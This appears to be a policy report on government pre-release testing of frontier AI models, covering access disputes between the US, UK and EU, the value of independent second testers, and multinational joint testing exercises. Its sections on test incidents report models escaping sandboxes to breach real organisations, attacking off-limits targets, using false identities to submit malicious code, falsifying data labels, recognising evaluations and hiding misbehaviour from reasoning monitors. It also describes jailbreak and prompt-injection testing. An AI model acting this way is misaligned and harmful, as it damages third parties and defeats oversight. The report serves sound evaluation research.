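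The US later eased the controls, and on 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) points out that this was five months after UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and three months after selected partners received Mythos 5. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But it did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

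### The request to withhold models from UK AISI

Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested another developer's model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week.

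Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the request of the American administration, but they had no confirmation that a request existed until 24 September. Politico reported that day that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Both companies declined to comment. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying, but it remains unclear whether the request was why the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

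A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, so this can be true only if the policy concerned who got access first. American organisations were using Mythos 5.1 while British testers were still waiting for access.

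Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged in a letter to MPs that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told the institute that nobody outside the US had it, which suggests that the company had not singled out Britain.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The administration, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

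Narayan confirmed the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reports that he was confident access would continue but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Argon test is weak evidence of a reversal, because Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request.

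Better evidence came on 1 December, when UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models had completed Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI was therefore supplying new models again, although it is unclear whether this test took place before release. It is also unclear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

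The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted about 40 days if access began on the day of the reported reversal, and longer if access began later.

| Model | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in April | No access |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | Not known, but tested the standard GPT-5.5 | Offered to the Commission in May |
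| Claude Mythos 5 | Tested before release in June | ENISA testing by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release in September | ENISA had access by 10 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Testing by 12 October | Not known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Results published on 1 December | Not known |

### Overlap, conflict and exclusion

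A developer could describe three separate problems as conflicting government demands, but only one of them is the burden of duplicated work.

Audits overlap when two governments want the same test, which can burden a developer with duplicate work. CAISI and UK AISI, for example, may have wanted the same test of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities.

In late 2026, the clearest overlap was in governments' questions about accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. The European Commission questioned both companies, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said several American states were also investigating. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which could mean reporting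 the same facts again.

Audits may also soon overlap more. Companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Illinois audits follow in 2028.

Government demands conflict when one government forbids or discourages what another wants. The September request probably saved Anthropic and OpenAI some staff time, because they had fewer testers to serve, but it also brought legal bills, negotiations and the risk of offending one of two governments. The June export controls cost Anthropic more, because it had to stop selling its best models. If it lost $1 million a week, to take an illustrative figure, three weeks off the market would cost as much as serving 15 extra testers at $200,000 each.

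The EU wanted access to Mythos but was excluded between April and September. Anthropic spent time on meetings but did not have to support a test. The exclusion mainly burdened the EU, which had to judge the danger from what Anthropic and the British published. Fewer requests from UK AISI would not have helped the EU, or helped Anthropic with the US government.

A conflict can still cause delay, one of the burdens of duplication. If the US government insists on going first, two tests that could have run at the same time have to run in sequence. Suppose the American review takes the full 30 days that the executive order of June 2026 allows, and UK AISI then needs two weeks. The developer would wait 44 days for both results instead of 30, and may prefer to release the model without the British test.

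### If the AI Office orders access and the US government objects

During the spring talks, the Commission could only ask for access to Mythos because it could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until August. A developer could now receive an order to provide access while its own government tells it not to.

A developer's legal position would depend on whether the American instruction was binding. The September request appears to have carried no legal penalty. A developer that followed such a request and defied the AI Office would risk a large European fine to avoid displeasing the White House. Some might still do so, because the US government showed in June how quickly it can replace a request with a prohibition.

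If the US government imposed export controls, the developer could face a European order to give access and an American ban on giving it, and neither would override the other. The developer could apply for an American licence or ask the AI Office to accept a narrower form of access. It could also challenge any Commission fine in the EU's courts. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches and requires the Commission to consider proportionality. The developer would presumably argue that it had no lawful way to comply, which is a reasonable defence, but no court has ruled on it.

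The AI Act might not cover Mythos 5.1. The Act applies to models on the EU market and largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations when it launched, so the AI Office may have had no power to demand access to it. The US government could therefore prevent the AI Office from demanding access to a model by keeping the model out of Europe.

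If a model is on sale in Europe, the US has already let foreigners use it, so it has little reason to object if the AI Office tests the same product. Conflict is more likely over things customers never receive, such as the model's weights, its source code or a version with reduced safeguards.

The Commission takes a fairly broad view of its powers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt the Act applies to the July breaches, which happened during tests. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules to the test phase, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

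There is no public evidence that the AI Office has ordered access to a model, or that the US government has told a developer to defy such an order. The Commission has so far asked questions. In October it asked about the companies' security, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models after release. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

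According to unnamed sources in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Formal proceedings would give the AI Office more reason to seek access to the models involved. They could also provoke Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

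### Should the home government test first?

The security argument for letting the US review models first is strongest for models that can find unknown flaws in software. An attacker who steals such a model, or bypasses its safeguards, can immediately use it against government networks. If US agencies test it first, they can repair their systems before more people gain access. Each new recipient also adds some risk of a leak. The US government can also make an American developer withdraw a dangerous model, so it has good reason to want test results early.

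Keeping British testers away probably does little to prevent theft, though, because UK AISI can run many of its tests while the model stays on the developer's servers. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, the US would gain more by making developers improve their security than by delaying a trusted ally's tests.

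Allied governments object that they face the same attacks. Attackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, according to The Jakarta Post. An ally that gets access to a model late has less time to prepare. In April, UK AISI's early access let the British government warn businesses within about a week of the announcement. After the June controls, the Commission called security a shared problem and said the measures should not discriminate against partners, Minval Politika reports. The UK's Cabinet Office argued in September that no country could tackle these risks alone.

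When the US excludes British testers, it also loses the benefit of their findings. If OpenAI did fix the jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5, American customers benefited as much as British ones.

The security argument justifies a short head start for a model with unusual hacking abilities. It is a much weaker reason to hold back every new frontier model, which is the policy the American official described. The reported request also had no time limit, and a fixed deadline would remove much of the allies' objection. The US could also let UK AISI test at the same time as its own agencies, unless it believed the institute was likely to leak, but the official did not give that reason.

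## What a second test adds and what it risks

If American and British institutes both test a model, the British institute could repeat the American test, test for the same danger by another method, or test for a different danger. Suppose CAISI measures whether a model can take over a simulated company network. UK AISI would repeat the test if it ran the same model on the same network with the same instructions, and would use another method if it built its own network. If it measured whether the model could help a novice grow a virus, it would be testing for a different danger, and cancelling that test would leave that danger unmeasured. Only the repeat is strictly duplication, though all three kinds of test take up the developer's time.

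Even a strict repeat can expose errors. An outside repeat might have caught the misconfigured health test that made OpenAI revise Astra's scores 19 days after launch. But a repeat on the same equipment is mostly useful for ruling out luck. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated company network, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate after 12 successes in 12 runs is about 74% to 100%, so chance can't explain the result.

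In all of these runs, however, an error in the network's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A thirteenth run would have had the same error, but a second team that rebuilt the network from its design might have noticed that the models were skipping a stage. UK AISI itself disclosed the error and plans to start future tests from both outside and inside the network.

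### How much more two testers find

Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each tester finds it with probability p. If the testers' misses are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds the flaw is

1 − (1 − p)²

If two testers each have a 60% chance of finding a flaw, and their results are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and at least one will find it 84% of the time.

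Testers who work in similar ways tend to miss the same things. If their misses have correlation r, the probability becomes

1 − [(1 − p)² + r·p(1 − p)]

The extra term follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a find as 0, each tester's result has variance p(1 − p). A correlation of r between the two results adds r times that variance to the chance that both testers miss.

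| Chance that one tester finds the flaw | Two testers, r = 0 | Two testers, r = 0.5 | Two testers, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 60% | 84% | 72% | 60% |
| 90% | 99% | 94.5% | 90% |

Subtracting p from the formula gives the second tester's contribution, which is p(1 − p)(1 − r). It is largest when each tester has an even chance of finding the flaw. It is small when testers nearly always fail, and also when they nearly always succeed, because then little is left to find.

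Adding more testers doesn't make up for a high correlation between their results. Suppose each tester has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw (p = 0.6). For half of all flaws, shared methods make all testers succeed or fail together, while for the other half their results are independent. On average, two testers then find 72% of flaws and five find 79.5%, but no number of testers can find more than 80%, whereas two fully independent testers would find 84%.

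Shared methods raise r because they carry shared assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions that must hold before anyone can treat a model's failure on a test as reassuring: the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, they have chosen practice tasks that any dangerous model could do, and they have got the model to perform at its best. The paper argues that developers should publish and justify these assumptions. Two institutes that share methods can get the same assumption wrong. If both use the same benchmark and it omits an unusual route to a weapon, both will miss a model that takes that route. If both use the same software to prompt the model and it gets poor results, both will underestimate the model.

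The correlation can also fall below zero if testers divide the work. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers tell outsiders about known vulnerabilities, which would have this effect because the second tester could search elsewhere. But a tester who knows what the first one found can't provide independent confirmation of it.

A clean result from a second tester can also lower the estimated chance of a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular flaw, and p is again 0.6. One clean test lowers the chance to 4.3%. A second lowers it to 1.7% if the testers are independent or 3.0% if r is 0.5, but leaves it at 4.3% if r is 1.

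### What additional testers have found

The most detailed published cases involve OpenAI. In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

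CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the flaws by attacking the released version, so testing before launch had missed them. CAISI probably found them because its team knew both conventional hacking and the weaknesses of AI agents. A tester with only one of these skills might have stopped when the vulnerabilities looked harmless.

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. It tested prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers a version of the model that would not refuse requests and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. According to VentureBeat, it found seven universal exploits over four rounds of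 testing ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says it assessed all the reports and that some led to changes in its products, enforcement or training. CEPA made a broader claim, that OpenAI had fixed every vulnerability in time.

These safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, which suggests that UK AISI found things that others had missed. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other testers, because OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and had shown UK AISI details that attackers would not have. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find. It did not publish how many of UK AISI's reports duplicated other testers' findings, which would be the best measure of what an extra tester added.

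Anthropic has had a similar experience. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that government researchers found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities in both companies' models.

GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case of two tests producing different results on the same risk. OpenAI tested whether a model stuck on a hacking exercise would cheat by attacking something off limits. It used some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic set of such exercises, and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby equipment that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But in UK AISI's simulated exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs.

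In UK AISI's later report, Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The two tests rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders. Someone who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that the new model was much better at respecting limits.

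The reversal doesn't prove that Astra is worse. Astra may complete more attacks partly because it is a better hacker. It also often suspected that UK AISI's environment was a simulation, and UK AISI did not know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. Apollo's results favour Astra, which falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But OpenAI warns that its planted equipment covered only two services in one kind of exercise. OpenAI designed that test after its own models attacked Hugging Face, whereas UK AISI based its test on real cases of models attacking open-source software projects. Each organisation looked for a failure it had reason to expect, which is a good argument for having more than one organisation run tests.

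These cases show that an additional tester can find important flaws, but they are too few and too selective to measure how often one does. Developers have more reason to publicise a flaw they have fixed than a test that found nothing, though some negative results are available. Four organisations searched Astra for jailbreaks without finding a severe one, and UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research. Even with these results, there is too little data to calculate p or r.

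Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how much their testers' findings overlap. The overlap can be used to estimate how many flaws both testers missed, even though developers regard it as waste. Suppose one tester finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws, so if the two worked independently, it probably found about half of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 20. Together they found 16, leaving about 4. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many animals in a second catch were also in the first. If the testers share methods, their findings will overlap more and the estimate of remaining flaws will be too low.

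### Limits that more tests leave in place

Additional tests help less when every tester faces the same scientific problem. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that *The 2026 International AI Safety Report*, by more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluations often fail to anticipate how AI performs in the real world. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. She said each step from a single model to a system of several agents adds sources of variation.

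Zero Energy shows how far a test can be from real use. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, lacked one common Windows defence and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. If three more institutes ran the same test, they would be more certain about what happens on that network, but not about what would happen on a bank's.

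Models that recognise tests cause a similar problem. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it can detect every institute's tests, then all the institutes will report good behaviour. In the formula, r is close to 1 for flaws that a model would show only when it didn't detect a test.

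A different method may help a little. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and let Astra take the next step, with simulated tools. Astra mentioned being evaluated in only 9.6% of these runs. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government institute couldn't easily run this test because it has no comparable record of private work, so adding outside testers is no substitute for testing by the developer. The replay may also miss some misbehaviour, because the monitor judged it by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become less likely to reveal what it was doing wrong.

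Test results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results. But he also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Finding a flaw is often convincing even when the test is artificial, but the value of a clean result depends much more on the quality of the test, and repeating a test doesn't make it better.

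### Each test site adds risk

Testers who measure a model's hacking ability often turn off its safeguards and tell it to attack. In 2026, this practice led models at two outside testers to act against real people and organisations.

Irregular ran exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the error arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, and the models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed.

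A few days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also broken into a real website from Irregular's test environment. Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers. A single error at a popular tester had therefore exposed the public to several companies' models.

UK AISI's incident had a different cause. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but had not told them clearly what they were allowed to do with that access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a model used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, and a project maintainer rejected it. UK AISI stopped the runs within about an hour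 of detecting unusual traffic, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier. It found no evidence that the activity caused harm.

OpenAI added that its model had used a login token that another developer's model had left in public. A site that tests several companies' models would reduce this risk by testing them at separate times or by removing whatever each one leaves behind.

Developers' own tests can also cause incidents. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own evaluation and involved a more sophisticated escape than anything at Irregular or UK AISI. Cancelling every outside test would still leave developers' own test sites running. But each additional site is another network that someone must configure correctly and watch, often with the safeguards off.

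Testers can make their sites safer, but this can make the tests somewhat less realistic. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after the incident, UK AISI began building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring that should detect and block a misbehaving agent. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. In October it said it had not finished work on its test environment. Several institutes could also share one well-defended site, leaving fewer networks to secure. But a fault there could affect all their results, as the error at Irregular affected several developers.

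An example with invented figures shows how much the value of a second test depends on r, the correlation between testers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $100 million of damage if nobody found it before release, and p is 0.6. If r is 0.5, a second tester raises the chance of finding the flaw by 12 percentage points, which prevents $1.2 million of expected damage. Suppose the test costs the developer $200,000 and carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $50 million, for a total expected cost of $700,000. The second test is then worth running. If r is 0.8, it isn't, because it prevents only $480,000 of expected damage. The developer pays for the test, but other people may suffer from either the flaw or the accident.

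### Independence from developers and governments

Testers can also make the same mistakes because they have the same interests. NPR reports that METR has disclosed a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, since it needs access to their unreleased models and uses their products for free. METR says it takes no other payment from them. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although another part of Accenture's business promotes Anthropic's products. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and many of the qualified people have worked with the companies or know those who do. Five private testers who all hope to be invited to test the next model may not provide five fully independent checks.

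Government institutes are a useful addition to private testers because they don't need developers' money. But they need developers' consent, so they too have some reason to avoid offending developers. A government may also prefer a particular result. CAISI has to defend American companies against foreign rules, while Britain hopes to attract AI companies. Because these motives differ, the two governments are less likely to play down the same finding than two offices of one government.

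But an American government that wants to hide a bad result can also try to delay the British test. Its request to developers in September 2026 showed that this was possible. British testers provide a real check only if they can get the model without American permission and publish what they find. A second test kept secret may still help the developer fix a flaw, but it gives the public no reason to trust the first.

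Some benefits of independence don't require another site or copy of the model. Both Anthropic and UK AISI asked METR to examine their incidents, and Anthropic planned to give it all the transcripts and some access to the models. A reviewer with transcripts can check whether the first tester counted successes correctly, overlooked signs that the model recognised the test, or misunderstood how the model reached its goal. This would confirm most routine results safely and with little extra work. The reviewer couldn't learn what the model would have done in a different test, so the case for running the model again is strongest when the model is highly capable and the second tester has its own method.

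## The international network and its shared test methods

An institute can check or reuse another institute's test only if it knows which version of the model the testers used, what instructions they gave it and how they scored the answers. Ten governments are developing common methods for this in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Common methods could reduce developers' work, because institutes that test in the same way can ask for the same kind of access. Developers might also face fewer tests if an institute that understood a foreign result decided it didn't need to run its own.

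### Members and aims

Governments announced the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India has an institute but is not a member, and neither are the Chinese associations or the reported institutes in Brazil and Israel. Araujo and colleagues list Germany and Italy among the countries that promised at Seoul to help develop the Network, but neither is a member in its own right.

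The Network has no regulatory powers, so it can't make a developer submit a model or make a member accept another member's findings. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) describes the Network's work as exchanging knowledge to help countries align on best practices. The EU AI Office keeps its powers under the AI Act but can't transfer them to the Network.

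At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped the original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and refocused on the science of measuring AI. The UK became Network Coordinator, so it helps to shape the work but has no authority over the other members.

MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. When Britain renamed its own institute, critics feared that some harms would go unaddressed, and the same worry applies to the Network. There is some evidence for it. All three of the Network's published joint testing exercises took place before the change, and its first guidance document since then leaves out tests of safeguards. But the members were already more interested in methods than in results, and they still agree that evaluators should consider how safeguards work in different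 languages. The new name also suits the US government, which had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute six months earlier.

The US is open about its aims in the Network. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will continue to advocate for American interests. Other members presumably pursue their interests too. The choice of which harms to test for might give a country an advantage, although a method for calculating an error margin does not. CAISI also influences the Network's methods, since the Network based its guidance partly on a NIST draft, so developers who already follow NIST will have the least to change.

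### Three joint testing exercises

In a joint testing exercise, several institutes run agreed tests on the same model and compare their methods and results. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each member did in the Network's three exercises and found no later exercise by October 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Leaders | Other members known to have run models |
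|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | None recorded |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents, two more in the hacking tests | Fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, and hacking | Singapore, UK | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

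In the 2024 pilot exercise, the US institute ran the multilingual benchmark, and the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the pilot among the first real signs of collaboration between institutes, but asked whether doubts about the US institute's future would hamper it. The institute survived, but it only commented on the hacking analysis in the second exercise and took no part in the third.

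Two papers from January 2026 report on the later exercises, but their results are older than that date suggests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the language tests of the second exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third.

### Safeguards in ten languages

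For the second exercise, the institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and translated them into up to nine other languages, though for some languages they translated only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in every language on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Another AI model then rated whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and people who knew the language checked the ratings. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

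Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The rates were slightly lower in most other languages than in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the rates were lower in English than in other languages. The results are only indicative, because the institutes mostly ran each test once and had few graders per language.

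The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. It often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether he could run a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

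A good translation doesn't always preserve what a prompt tests. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a helpful answer there would be harmless. A government that received only the overall score would not know that some prompts made no sense under its own laws.

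### Testing agents for fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The rest were harmless but easy to do unsafely, such as emailing a document when the address book listed two people with the same name.

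The institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools into each of eight languages. This was harder than translating questions, because a tool could stop working if someone translated a name in the task but not in the tool's code. The larger of the two models tested passed about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23%.

These figures reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't carry out certain harmless tasks. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures, which could make an agent look more dangerous than it was. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of task and extra measures that distinguish unsafe behaviour from technical failure.

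Grading was also less reliable than in the second exercise. Two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were mostly too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than people. An institute therefore can't correct another's automated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

France tried a different prompt for the judges, using its own model. The original prompt asked each judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. France replaced that question with one about whether the tools had worked. South Korea tested models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, but one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version. South Korea could not tell whether the model or the judge caused that result.

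### How one setting changed a score

The hacking tests in the third exercise give the clearest example of a setting that changed a result. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute ran two models, E and F, on capture-the-flag tasks at different temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each next word. On a set of 79 tasks called Intercode, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score by about 39%. The model tried many more approaches, but they were less successful. Temperature affected Model F's score much less, probably because other settings limited its randomness.

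The choice of temperature could change which model looks more dangerous. In one set of runs, Model E scored 67.5% on Intercode and Model F scored 56.5%. If Model E's score fell by 39%, it would be about 41%, well below Model F's. Two competent institutes using different temperatures could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders on the same tasks. A third institute could explain the disagreement only if both had recorded the setting. It couldn't apply a standard correction, since South Korea found no significant effect from temperature when it tested another model on the fraud and leak tasks.

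The exercise also revealed errors in the tests. In one Intercode task, the model was told to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues report that this directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that used the same task would have the same problem, and would find it only by reading what the model did.

Some findings suggest that tests could use less computing. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved the results, and ten attempts per task gave little more certainty than five. Halving the limit and the number of attempts would help developers that supply computing for outside tests, but the findings came from weak models on short tasks. Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress on UK AISI's simulated company network when it reached a limit of 100 million tokens, so a low limit would have hidden much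 of what it could do.

### Who runs the tests

An institute that takes part in an exercise may not be able to repeat it. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking results, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method. There is also no record that Canada's institute ran models, so a lack of national wealth isn't the only cause. Kenya and Canada may have chosen these roles, and the reports may have left out some of what they did.

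Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the exercise. They argue that an institute that contributes questions to a test someone else controls can't decide what counts as dangerous, or continue the work when the exercise ends. Their proposal would make the institutes more independent, but if the models were unreleased, developers would have to serve up to ten organisations instead of two or three. The exercises mostly used openly downloadable models, which add almost no work for the developer.

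### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published the points on which its members agreed, which NIST called a preliminary consensus. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight:

- Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they design or run a test.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
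- They should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Reports should include uncertainty, and tests should resemble real use.
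- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

A competent tester is unlikely to object to any of these. They are still useful to a developer, who can cite them if an institute asks for access without saying what it wants to find out. But they don't specify a common test, form of access or timetable.

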